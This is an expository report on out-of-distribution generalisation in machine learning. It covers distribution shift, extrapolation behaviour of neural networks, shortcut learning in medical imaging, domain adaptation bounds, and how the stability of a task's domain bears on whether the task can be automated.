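# Generalisation beyond the training data, and which tasks can be automated by learning from data

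## What it means to generalise beyond the training data

Machine learning is a way of getting a computer to do a task without writing out the rules. An engineer collects examples of the task done correctly, and a training program adjusts a general-purpose mathematical function until its outputs match the examples. The function is useful only if it also gives right answers for inputs that were not among the examples, which is called generalisation. Usually the new inputs come from the same source as the old ones. For example, a program trained on one hospital's X-rays may be used to read more X-rays from that hospital. Generalisation beyond the training data, or out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation, concerns inputs that differ systematically from the examples, for instance because they come from another hospital or because the task itself is new. Much of the argument over which human work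 machines can take over is about how well they handle such inputs and how often the work involves them.

### Fitting a network to examples

An artificial neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) uses the example of a network that sorts small pictures into cats and everything else. Each picture of 28 by 28 pixels enters the network as a list of 784 numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by some parameters, adds others, and then applies a fixed nonlinear function, which usually replaces negative results with zero. The last layer outputs a probability that the picture shows a cat. The training program compares that output with the correct label, computes a penalty called the loss, and changes every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this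 process with many more examples.

With that common kink, the finished function is a surface of flat pieces that meet at their edges, which is why Freeborn accepts that networks are, taken literally, curve fitters. The surface covers every possible input, including inputs that resemble no example, so the network always gives an answer. But the examples constrain the surface only near where they lie, and a close fit to them is weak evidence that the network will do well on new cases. Freeborn recounts a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues trained networks on random labels. The networks fitted the labels perfectly, which can only be memorisation, yet networks of the same design did well on new cases when the labels were real.

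Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, go through several stages of training. In pretraining, the model predicts the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, and the correct answer is whatever comes next in the text. Fine-tuning continues this on a smaller collection chosen for a purpose, such as instructions paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model produces attempts, a person or a program scores them, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In-context learning changes no parameters. The user puts examples or instructions into the prompt, and the model's output follows their pattern.

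*Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an input can resemble the data from one training stage but not another, because each stage has its own mix of data. For example, a coding request in an odd format may resemble plenty of pretraining text but nothing in the fine-tuning data. If the model fails on it, the model has the knowledge but has not followed the instruction, and this needs a different remedy from missing knowledge.

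### What a held-out test measures

A distribution, written P, is the set of probabilities with which different inputs x and correct answers y turn up together. What an engineer would like to know is the expected loss of the network f under P:

$$L_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x), y)]$$

Here ℓ is the loss, or penalty, on a single case, and the formula averages it over all the cases P could produce, weighted by how often each occurs. We can't compute this average because we don't have all the cases. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes the standard substitute, which is the average loss over the training examples. That average makes the network look better than it is, because training fitted the network to those examples. Engineers therefore set aside a random part of the data before training and measure the loss on that part.

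The held-out average is a good estimate of $L_P(f)$ provided that all the cases are independent draws from the same P. Statisticians abbreviate this assumption to i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed), and Budnikov, Bykova and Yamshchikov (2024), in *Generalization potential of large language models*, describe it as a common setting for studying generalisation. Under it the estimate can be very precise: if a network scores 90% on 10,000 random test cases, its accuracy under P is known to within about 0.6 percentage points. But the shuffle that makes the estimate fair also ensures that the test cases come from the same hospitals, cameras and years as the training cases. Suppose the cases met in use follow another distribution, Q. Then

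$$L_Q(f) = L_P(f) + [L_Q(f) - L_P(f)]$$

and the test set carries information about the first term only. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, draws the line in the same place. Classical theory controls the gap between the measured loss and $L_P(f)$, while distribution shift, meaning any difference between P and Q, adds a term of its own. Ten times as much test data from P would do nothing to the bracket. This matters for reading published scores, because, as Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) noted in *WILDS*, most of the datasets then in wide use drew their training and test sets from one distribution.

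There is no general limit on how bad the bracketed term can be. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* gives the extreme case of a yes-or-no task in which Q reverses every answer, so a network that is perfect under P is always wrong under Q. No training method can guard against that. Generalisation to Q is possible only if something ties Q to P, and the usual kinds of shift are defined by what stays fixed between the two.

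### Kinds of shift

Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer to any given input stays the same. For example, a translation system trained mostly on news articles has to handle slang and typing errors when it is used on social media comments, but the correct translation of a given sentence does not change. If engineers know how much more common each kind of input has become, they can give those examples more weight in training. This correction fails for inputs that had no chance of appearing in the training data, because there are no examples of them to weight. Statisticians describe such inputs as outside the support of the training distribution.

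Label shift is a change in how common each label is, while the cases with a given label look the same as before. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia detector trained in August on X-rays, 0.1% of which showed the disease. In January it flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray as it did in August, but more patients have it.

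Concept shift means that the right answer to the same input changes. For example, two professional translators may follow different conventions, so one would mark a sentence correct that the other would mark as an error. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls this the hardest kind of dataset shift for any system that learns from examples, because the change happens outside the learning procedure and no system can be robust to arbitrary changes in the rule that links inputs to answers. Fields of work differ greatly in how much concept shift they have, and those with little are the stable domains.

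In a subpopulation shift, the groups of cases stay the same but their proportions change. In a land-use task that Koh and colleagues assembled from satellite images, a network trained by the standard method of the time correctly classified 55.3% of images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa. Its accuracy would be about 53% on a test set with nine images from the Americas for every one from Africa, but about 44% on a test set with equal numbers. Koh and colleagues therefore score such tasks by accuracy on the worst group. They treat shifts as a separate case when the test data come from a source, such as a hospital or a camera, that contributed nothing to training.

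These categories overlap in practice, and writers define them differently. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, defines concept shift as any change in the probability of an answer given the input. Label shift usually changes this probability too, as in the next example, where no patient's correct diagnosis has changed. This report uses "concept shift" more narrowly, for cases where the correct answer to the same input changes.

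### A medical test at two prevalences

A test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 90% of the people who are ill and clears 90% of those who are not. If 100 of 1,000 people tested are ill, the test flags 90 of them and 90 of the 900 healthy people, so half of the positive results are correct. If only 10 of the 1,000 are ill, it flags 9 of them and 99 of the 990 healthy people, so 9 of the 108 positive results are correct, or about 8%.

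The test itself has not changed, and Lipton and colleagues prove that under label shift a fixed classifier keeps the same error rate within each true class, because its output depends on the illness only through the image. Overall accuracy also stays the same, at 90% in both groups. A hospital that monitored only accuracy would therefore see no problem, but a doctor used to half of all positives being real would now see eleven false alarms for each true one.

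The same arithmetic lets the hospital estimate the prevalence without confirming any diagnoses. The share of people flagged equals 0.1 plus 0.8 times the prevalence, which gives 18% in the first group and 10.8% in the second, so the hospital can work back from the share flagged to the prevalence. Lipton and colleagues extend this to any number of classes. The method depends on the shift being label shift. If the hospital had also bought a new scanner, the calculation would still produce an estimate, but it could be wrong.

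### Three senses of "unlike the training data"

The kinds of shift describe whole streams of cases. When a disease's prevalence falls from 10% to 1%, each individual patient may still look ordinary. A particular case can also be called "unlike the training data", but the phrase then has at least three meanings that people often confuse.

A model can face a familiar task with inputs that look different from its training data, such as the same kinds of tumour on another laboratory's slides or the same animals in another camera's images. Failures in these cases often come from shortcuts, which are features that predicted the answer in the training data but do not predict it where the model is used.

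A case can also combine familiar parts in a new way. Handling such cases is called compositional generalisation. VIMA-BENCH, a set of tests for robotic manipulation described in *Investigating the Role of Instruction Variety and Task Difficulty in Robotic Manipulation* (2024), has a level at which the system has been trained on red objects and on squares but never on a red square. *COGITAO* (2025), a framework of visual puzzles, is designed to separate compositional generalisation from changes of appearance. In one set of experiments, a network trains on single transformations of a picture and some pairs of them, and is then tested on unseen pairs or chains of three. In another, the transformations stay the same but their surroundings become more complex, for example with three or four objects instead of one or two. Compositional generalisation is harder to identify outside such constructed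 tests. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) remarks that it is hard to define empirically despite its clear mathematical definition, and part of the difficulty must be that somebody has to decide what counts as a part.

A system may also face new kinds of task, whose goal and test of success never appeared in training. VIMA-BENCH keeps whole tasks out of its training data to test this. Good performance on new backgrounds is weak evidence of good performance on new tasks, and a claim that a system "generalises" is hard to assess until its author specifies which kind of generalisation is meant.

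It is hard to know whether an input is new to a large language model, because the pretraining data are vast and often undisclosed. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this problem by studying a small case. It trains a model from scratch on machine-written children's stories that should contain no typing errors, then inserts one error into each of a chosen share of the words. The errors are therefore fairly certain to be new to that model, which nobody could say of a model trained on a large part of the web.

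### The dispute over interpolation

People often say that neural networks interpolate well and extrapolate badly, meaning that they can fill in between their examples but not go past them. Freeborn cites a demonstration that Marcus published in 2018, in which a small network learned from a few even numbers to return whatever number it received. It worked on nearby even numbers but gave nonsense for odd ones.

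Whether the summary is true depends on what "between" means. Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, sets out the usual geometry, in which each example is a point whose coordinates are its input numbers. The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of these points, with non-negative weights that add up to one. It is a line segment in one dimension and a polygon in two. Estimating a value at a new point inside the hull is interpolation. Outside the hull, Ord distinguishes extrapolation, which goes further along directions in which the examples already vary, from hyperpolation, which goes in a direction in which they never vary. Hyperpolation can sometimes succeed. For example, a person who sees a hyperbola of lamplight on a wall can infer the whole cone of light, because the cone is the simpler shape.

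Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, applied the inside-or-outside definition to real data and concluded that interpolation almost never happens. They start from a theorem about points scattered evenly in a ball. As the number of dimensions d grows, a new point almost surely falls outside the hull unless there are more than about $2^{d/2}/d$ examples. That is about eleven trillion examples at 100 dimensions, and the little cat picture has 784 dimensions. They then checked image collections. For ImageNet, a large photograph collection, they used features computed by a trained network and found 90% of test images inside the hull with 10 features, 26% with 20 and 1% with 30, out of the network's 512. Earlier, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had noted that high-dimensional data require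 extrapolation even in the i.i.d. case, and *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) had reported that every test image of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, lies outside the hull.

An obvious objection is that averaging pixels is the wrong notion of "between". If a one-handed clock is photographed with its hand at one and again at two, the average of the two photographs shows two faint hands. A photograph of the hand halfway between one and two is not a mixture of them, although its angle is exactly in the middle. Balestriero and colleagues anticipated this objection. They built data governed by a single hidden number, like the angle, and showed that new points still fell outside the hull. They are right about the hull, but a network that has in effect recovered the angle may still be interpolating.

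Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, looked for such hidden numbers. He used a second network to compress the activity of the 128 units in the last layer before the network's decision. Eight numbers, and in some cases four, were enough to preserve the original accuracy, and most test images lay inside the hull in that compressed space. When he kept 16 numbers, about half of the test images fell outside, so he could check whether being inside the hull predicted errors. It was an unreliable guide, and distance from the nearest training example was generally a better one. The networks were small and the images were handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, so the result may not apply to large models. Freeborn thinks both sides are probably right about the particular space each is describing.

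The dispute settles that the convex hull of the raw data does not separate the inputs networks handle correctly from those they get wrong, and Balestriero and colleagues themselves call for a better definition. It leaves open how networks behave when the data distribution changes. The test images in the benchmark comparisons lay outside the hull but came from the same distribution as the training images, so classifying them correctly is no evidence that a network will work at a new hospital or on a new task. Nor does the claim that a network "only interpolates" show that it will fail in those settings.

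An engineer whose tumour detector has to work at a new hospital can rely on the network to handle slides from a hospital it wasn't trained on, or she can collect slides from that hospital and add them to the training data. The prospects for automating human work therefore depend on both how far systems generalise beyond their training data and how much of that work people can include in the data.

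## What a neural network does outside its training data

Training examples do not determine what a network should do outside the range they cover. For example, between −π and π, the polynomial x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5040 + x⁹/362880 differs from sin x by less than 0.007, so a modest number of noisy measurements would fit both. At 3π, sin x is zero, while the polynomial is about 796. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026), Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues argue that the way a rule continues beyond the training window is not identifiable from data inside it, meaning that no amount of such data would single out one continuation. This is because infinitely many rules agree inside the window to any chosen tolerance and differ by any amount outside it.

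Two networks of the same design were trained on values of the sine from that window. One received x as its input and the other received sin x and cos x. Both had an average error of 0.3% inside the window, so their training scores did not show how differently they would perform outside it. Between π and 3π, the error was 155.9% for the network that received x and still 0.3% for the other. The engineer who chose sin x and cos x as inputs had assumed that the process repeats, and had nearly supplied the answer by including sin x. If the polynomial had been the true rule, the network with these inputs would have had an error of 99.8%.

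More data from the window helps less than one might expect. Suppose two candidate rules differ by ε (as a root mean square) inside the window, and each of n measurements carries random noise of size σ. Aguilar and colleagues prove that any procedure for choosing between them will, for at least one of the two, pick correctly with a probability of at most

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{n}}{2\sigma}\right)$$

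where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With ε = 0.01, σ = 0.1 and 100 measurements, this limit is 69%, and a coin toss would give 50%. A held-out test is one such procedure. With 10,000 measurements the limit all but disappears for this pair of rules, but there are always other pairs that lie closer together. Measurements taken just past the edge are worth far more, because that is where the candidates separate.

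### No free lunch, and the reply from simplicity

The no-free-lunch theorems of the 1990s sound even more discouraging. According to one of them, every learning method gets 50% of unseen cases right when averaged over all possible yes-or-no tasks. To see why, suppose that four cases are unseen. There are 16 ways to label them, all equally likely whatever the training labels were, so any four guesses include two correct ones on average.

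The theorem assumes that all labellings are equally likely. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) dispute this assumption in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. They measure the complexity of a dataset by the length of the shortest program that prints it. A random string has at most about a one in 500,000 chance of being compressible by 20 bits or more, but real datasets compress well. Networks have a matching simplicity bias, meaning that they favour outputs with short descriptions. Even untrained language models, whose parameters are random, give more probability to simple sequences of numbers. Networks designed for photographs also generalised on tables of flight delays and advertising clicks after the researchers reshaped the tables into pictures.

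This explains well why one kind of network can learn so many tasks. It explains much less about distribution shift, which Goldblum and colleagues treat as a separate matter. The sine and the polynomial are both smooth and short to write down, so a general preference for simple rules does not determine which one a network learns. What counts as simple also depends on the network. The network given plain x produced a curve that levelled off, although a mathematician would find "it repeats" the simpler description.

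### Straight lines and constant answers

A ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and the output of a ReLU network with a single input is a chain of straight segments. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) fitted such a network to x² for x between −3 and 3. The segments follow the curve closely inside that range. There are no examples beyond the last bend to create another, so the final segment continues in a straight line. The slope of x² at 3 is 6, so the network continues as roughly 6x − 9. This gives about 51 at x = 10, where x² is 100, and would give about 591 at x = 100, where x² is 10,000.

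Adding examples from inside the training range does not correct the network's errors outside it. When Rocha and colleagues raised the number of evenly spaced examples from 5 to 150, the error inside the range fell from 0.399 to 0.052 because training positioned the bends in the fitted line better, but the line's outer segments were still straight.

Any chain with finitely many segments must eventually become straight, but this could happen near the training data or far from it. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that an idealised two-layer network, infinitely wide and trained in infinitely small steps, quickly becomes straight along any line leading away from the origin. Ordinary trained networks behaved the same way in their experiments, where a straight line accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the predictions outside the data. Networks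 built from other fixed functions fail differently. When Rocha and colleagues fitted a network of sigmoids, which flatten at both ends, to the same curve, it levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. A network of GELUs, a smooth relative of the ReLU that is common in language models, returned about 1,100 at x = 200, where the correct value is 40,000.

As inputs become less like the training data, image classifiers' predictions often move towards one constant answer, roughly the best guess possible without seeing the input. With ten equally common classes, that guess gives each class a probability of 10%. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) reported this pattern in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, after testing networks on eight datasets with shifts such as added noise or sketches in place of photographs. They measured the size of each shift by how easily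 a small model could be trained to tell the new data from the training data.

Kang and colleagues traced this to the later layers. Each layer multiplies its input by parameters called weights and adds parameters called biases, which do not depend on the input. Unfamiliar images matched the weights less well, so the signal shrank from layer to layer until the biases dominated the output. The accumulated biases came close to the best single answer to give for every input. The researchers found exceptions, including adversarial inputs (images altered on purpose to fool the network), and could not fully explain when the tendency holds.

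The two patterns are compatible. Rocha and colleagues expect the output to keep rising or falling in a straight line when a network has few inputs and an unlimited numerical output. They expect a constant output when the network produces a set of probabilities or its design keeps internal signals within bounds. They consider the constant more dangerous in some respects, since a plausible average arouses less suspicion than an absurd number. That seems right for a network that recommends a drug dose, but a classifier that drifts towards equal probabilities at least shows low confidence, which some of the safeguards in a later section rely on.

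### When extrapolation succeeds

A ReLU network can continue a curve correctly beyond its training data if the curve is made of straight pieces and the training examples cover every bend. A network trained on |x| over a range that includes zero extrapolates with almost no error. But a network trained on three teeth of a fifty-tooth sawtooth will miss the other 47, although it could represent all of them.

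When a network has many inputs, its training examples have to vary in enough directions. Xu and colleagues proved that their idealised network, given enough data, learns a linear rule everywhere if the training inputs extend in every direction from the origin. If one input never changed during training, the data don't determine the slope along it. The researchers connect this to misleading correlations. If the camels in a photograph collection appear only in deserts, the combination "camel, no desert" is a direction missing from the data.

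Engineers can also build the nonlinear part of a rule into the network. For example, a standard method for finding the shortest route between towns repeatedly takes each neighbouring town, adds its known distance to the length of the connecting road, and keeps the smallest total. If the architecture takes the minimum, which is the nonlinear step, the trained part only has to learn addition, a linear operation that it can extrapolate. Xu and colleagues found that networks designed this way worked on larger maps and on road lengths outside the training range. But somebody has to know which operation to build in, or find it by searching through many designs.

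Rocha and colleagues claim that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if it computes something structurally equivalent to the process that generated the data. This is plausible as a condition for being exactly right at any distance from the training data, but it is too strict as a test of usefulness. Nobody has an exact law for what a tumour looks like, but a tumour detector may still be useful even if it is somewhat less accurate at a new hospital.

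### Shortcuts

Most practical failures involve inputs much closer to the training data than x = 100. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) traces many of these failures to shortcuts, which are rules that work on the training data but fail under other conditions. Its simplest example is a network that sorts pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network could have sorted them by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, because the moons were smaller. All three rules would do equally well on a random held-out test. When the researchers moved the objects, the network did no better than guessing, which showed that it had learned position. The same thing happens with photographs. Cows usually stand on grass in them, and classifiers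 often missed a cow on a beach.

A study of chest X-rays shows how a shortcut can inflate a test score. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 images from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai and Indiana University. They measured the AUC, the chance that the network scores a random image with pneumonia higher than a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5. A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images reached 0.931 on new images from those two systems, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

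The same network scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. It scored higher on the pooled images because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images showed pneumonia, against 1.2% of NIH's. About 91% of the pneumonia images in the pooled data came from Mount Sinai, but only about 20% of the others did. Ranking the images by hospital alone would score 0.861. Zech and colleagues also trained a network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from NIH and Mount Sinai. Geirhos and colleagues mention one possible clue to the hospital, a metal token that technicians place in the picture.

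This shows only that the shortcut was available. To test whether networks used it, Zech and colleagues assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system, with pneumonia in 5% of each group overall. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, the network performed about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals it was trained on. When the rate was 9% at one and 1% at the other, the score on the pooled test rose, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana. This is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital an image came from to predict pneumonia. The size of the loss in Indiana is less certain, because only 39 images there showed pneumonia and the 95% confidence interval for the score runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

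Performance can also drop within the same hospital. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024), a network detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with an AUC of 0.76, but its AUC was only 0.67 on a second, mostly later set of images from the same institution. A decline like this does not by itself indicate that the network used a shortcut, because many things can change in a hospital in a year.

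### Equally accurate networks that differ under shift

The star-and-moon network learned position every time because its architecture made position easy to use. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional design would have prevented this. In other cases, what a network learns depends partly on chance. D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained sets of networks that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. Networks in the same set had almost the same held-out accuracy, but their accuracy varied much more on tests that imitated the conditions of use. In one case, networks that graded eye disease differed most on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data.

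Underspecification occurs when the training procedure and the ordinary test leave several quite different networks equally acceptable. If a hospital carefully checks a network under local conditions and the supplier later retrains it by the same procedure, an unchanged test score therefore does not show that the hospital's check still holds.

### A bound on the error after a shift

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out how much error a shift can add in yes-or-no tasks. With P for training and Q for use, as before, let H be the set of all rules the network could implement. Then for any rule h in H,

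$$\epsilon_Q(h) \;\le\; \epsilon_P(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(P,Q) + \lambda$$

The first two symbols are the error rates of h under Q and under P. The term with d, the divergence, compares the inputs under P and Q. Half the divergence is the largest difference, for any pair of rules in H, between how often the two rules disagree under P and how often they disagree under Q. The last term, λ, is the best joint error, which is the smallest sum of errors under P and Q that any single rule in H achieves.

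The proof compares h with the best joint rule, h*. Under Q, h can be wrong only where it disagrees with h* or where h* is wrong. The rate of disagreement under Q is at most the rate under P plus half the divergence. Under P, the two rules can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Combining these facts gives the bound.

The stars and moons example meets the bound exactly. Suppose H contains only the shape rule and the position rule. They always agree in training and disagree half the time once the objects are placed at random, so half the divergence is 0.5. The shape rule is always right, so λ is zero. The position rule makes no errors in training, so the bound on its error rate with randomly placed objects is 50%, and it is in fact wrong half the time.

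For a large network, H is so rich that the bound is usually uninformative. If H includes both the hospital detector of Zech and colleagues and the rule that always answers no, the two disagree on more than 99.9% of Mount Sinai images and on less than 0.1% of NIH images, so the bound allows an error of about 100%. But the network trained at Mount Sinai reached an AUC of 0.717 at NIH, down from 0.802 on its own hospital's images, so an uninformative bound does not imply that performance will collapse. Also, nobody can measure λ without correct answers for cases from Q.

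In a companion result, *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (2010), Ben-David, Lu and colleagues considered an engineer who has labelled cases from P but only unlabelled ones from Q. They showed that learning can fail even when the right answer to every input is the same under P and Q. No method can guarantee a low error under Q unless both the inputs are similar, as measured by the divergence, and some rule in H does well on both distributions.

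### Learning the rule instead of the statistics

This doesn't mean that networks always settle on surface patterns. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on a puzzle. Each prompt shows three arbitrary tokens in the pattern ABA or ABB, followed by two new tokens, and the network has to add a third that repeats the pattern. After "dog cup dog, pen key" the answer is "pen", and after "dog cup cup, pen key" it is "key".

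To test whether a network represented the pattern separately from the particular tokens, Li and Webb recorded its average internal activity for each pattern. They then replaced one pattern's average with the other's mid-computation, and counted a flip if the answer switched to the one the other pattern requires. The flip rate was near 0% after training on 200 different examples and 100% after 100,000. With two patterns, it was 5% for a vocabulary of 100 tokens and close to 100% for 500 or more. Training on ten patterns instead of two raised the rate for the 100-token vocabulary to 95%.

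Li and Webb also built a shortcut into some training sets. Half of the tokens appeared only in the A role and the other half only in the B role, so a network could solve the puzzle by memorising each token's role. Ordinary test accuracy stayed near its maximum, but the flip rate fell from 98% to almost zero. When they reversed the roles at test time, networks trained with a vocabulary of 100 failed, but networks trained with a much larger vocabulary succeeded, even though the shortcut had always worked in training. Each of these training sets contained five million prompts, so the difference came from the variety of tokens, presumably because memorising the roles of thousands of tokens is harder than learning to compare them. This fits the remark by Geirhos and colleagues that enlarging a dataset does not by itself remove its shortcuts.

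Large language models are transformers, whose attention layers relate the tokens in a text to one another. Li and Webb expected that design to matter, but plain networks without attention also reached a flip rate of 100%. This need not contradict Xu and colleagues' finding that architecture was decisive, because they tested numbers outside the training range, whereas the reversed test used familiar tokens in new roles. Diverse training data can make a network less likely to learn a shortcut, but it does not show how a curve continues outside the training range.

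With small vocabularies, networks first solved the puzzle from token statistics. The flip rate rose sharply only when training continued long after accuracy had levelled off, so two networks with the same accuracy may have learned different things. Li and Webb caution that their models were small, their tasks were artificial, and the models developed only part of the machinery earlier researchers had found in large language models.

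### Forecasting behaviour that was never observed

Physical systems are a harder test because their behaviour can change in kind. A gently heated fluid may settle into a steady flow, but stronger heating makes the flow chaotic. Predicting chaotic flow from data on steady flow requires extrapolating beyond the observed range, as does predicting record-breaking weather.

In *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2026), Trede, Doll and colleagues tested neural networks outside their training data using the Lorenz equations, a three-variable model of convection that becomes chaotic when a heating parameter passes about 24.74. They trained a standard network and a constrained one only on lower values, where the system comes to rest, and the two did about equally well in that range. Above the threshold, only the constrained network reproduced the chaotic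 motion.

Their explanation is again identifiability. In the Lorenz equations, the parameter affects only one interaction between the variables, but the standard network allowed it to affect all of them. The training data did not determine these extra effects, which were harmless inside the training range but grew in proportion to the distance outside it. The constrained network had a penalty that pushed them towards zero. For a second system, a chemical oscillator, Trede and colleagues separated the parameter's effect on the system's resting point from its effect on how fast the system moves towards or away from that point. With this change, the networks predicted both the onset of oscillations and their later disappearance, although the training data contained neither. The constraints assume that the parameter enters the equations in a simple way and in few places, which is true of these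 textbook systems but may not be true of messier ones.

Forecasting is easier when the system stays the same and only the forces on it change. Under patterns of forcing absent from its training data, the method in *Discovering Latent Response Laws in Forced Physical Systems* (2026) had errors of 3.20% for a heated plate, 1.56% for a robot arm and 14.14% for a vibrating structure. For a wider range of unseen conditions, *Discovering interpretable low-dimensional dynamics using maximum entropy* (2026) reports that most methods, including the one it introduces, forecast poorly without new data. That method improved once it received a short stretch of the new trajectory, as one would expect if a few observations from outside the training window can rule out continuations that no number of observations inside it could.

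## Judging whether the task's domain is stable

A network trained on past cases is useful only while those cases remain a guide to new ones, so an engineer who wants to automate a task has to judge how fast its domain changes. Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist who studies how people decide with little information, offered a rule for this in *How to Stay Smart in a Smart World* (2022). His stable-world principle is that complex algorithms work best in well-defined, stable situations with large amounts of data. In *Psychological AI*, Gigerenzer (2023) uses it to explain why programs beat the best chess players but big data did not predict the financial crisis of 2008. He thinks human intelligence evolved to deal with uncertainty, whether data are plentiful or scarce.

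### Small worlds and large ones

The principle rests on two older distinctions. In the 1950s, the statistician Leonard Savage wrote about what are now called small worlds, such as roulette, in which a decision-maker knows every possible future state and every consequence. In a large world, some states or consequences are unknown, or they keep changing. Neth and Gigerenzer (2015) point out in *Heuristics* that Savage thought even planning a picnic fell outside probability theory, because unexpected things may happen. The economist Frank Knight had earlier separated risk, where people can measure the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they can't.

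Savage didn't count chess as a small world either, since nobody can work through all its consequences. But chess is one of Gigerenzer's main examples of a game that suits complex algorithms. Its rules are fixed, and a program can play millions of games against itself. So a task doesn't have to be a small world for a program to learn it from data. Nobody could list every possible slide of a tumour, but a tumour detector can work if the correct diagnosis for a given slide doesn't change and new slides resemble the ones it was trained on.

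### Why simple rules sometimes predict better

Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, give a statistical argument for using simple methods. Imagine drawing many samples of the same size from one source and fitting the same kind of model to each. The bias is the gap between the average of the fitted curves and the true curve. The variance is how widely the individual curves scatter around their average. For squared errors,

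$$\text{total error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}$$

A rigid model has a large bias if it can't fit the true curve. A flexible model has a large variance because it also fits the chance variation in each sample.

Gigerenzer and Brighton fitted polynomials to samples of 30 daily temperatures from London in 2000. Raising the polynomial's degree, which lets it bend more often, always improved the fit to the sample, but a polynomial of degree 4 predicted other days best. They then invented a climate whose true curve had degree 3. A parabola (degree 2) predicted better than a polynomial of degree 10, even though only the latter can match the true curve.

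Simple rules of thumb can predict better than more complex methods for the same reason. One such rule, take-the-best, guesses which of two cities is larger from the most reliable clue, such as whether a city has a football team in the top league. It uses the next clue only if the first doesn't distinguish them. Across 20 datasets, it predicted more accurately than multiple regression, using an average of 2.4 clues where regression used 7.7.

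These results are evidence about scarce data but provide little evidence about instability, because the test cases came from the same collections as the training cases. Variance shrinks as samples grow, so in a stable domain a flexible model should eventually catch up. Gigerenzer's *Why Heuristics Work* (2008) gives an investment example of how long this might take. Twelve methods for optimising a portfolio, each fitted to ten years of data, failed to beat the rule of dividing the money equally among the funds. With 50 assets, they would have needed 500 years of data to beat it, and no stock market stays the same for that long. Instability matters here because it limits how much past data an engineer can use.

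A small model makes the limit exact. Suppose a quantity moves each week by a random step with standard deviation τ, and each weekly measurement carries independent noise with standard deviation σ. A forecaster predicts next week's true level by averaging the last k measurements. The expected squared error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k} + \tau^2\,\frac{(k+1)(2k+1)}{6k}$$

The first term is the noise, which averaging reduces. The second is the error from using out-of-date measurements, and it grows with k. If σ is 10 and τ is 1, averaging 17 weeks is best, with an error of about 12. Using only the latest week gives 101, and averaging 100 weeks gives about 35. If σ is 0.5 instead, using only the latest week is best, with an error of 1.25, and averaging ten weeks triples it. If τ is zero, averaging more weeks always reduces the error.

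### Kind and wicked environments

Robin Hogarth, another psychologist, studied when experience teaches people the right lessons. In what he called a kind learning environment, feedback is plentiful and accurate, and the situations in which people learn match those in which they apply the lesson. In a wicked environment, feedback is missing or misleading, or the situations don't match. One of his examples is an early twentieth-century New York physician who was famous for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He examined patients by feeling their tongues, which spread the disease from one to the next. His predictions kept coming true, so further experience only made him more confident.

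Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, while Gary Klein had studied experts, such as firefighters, whose intuitions were often right. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that people can trust an expert's intuition under two conditions. The environment must contain regular cues to what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those cues. Firefighting often meets both conditions, but picking individual stocks does not.

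The conditions apply fairly directly to machine learning, because a network also needs regular cues, and labels are its feedback. Slow feedback makes drift worse. A bank that makes five-year loans doesn't yet know how most of its recent loans will end, so a model trained on completed loans reflects the borrowers of several years ago.

But a task may still be worth automating when its environment is irregular. Kahneman and Klein noted that statistical formulas tend to beat human judges where the cues are weak, because statistical analysis can find weak cues and a formula applies them consistently. The engineer has to compare the system with the people who do the job now, who face the same instability.

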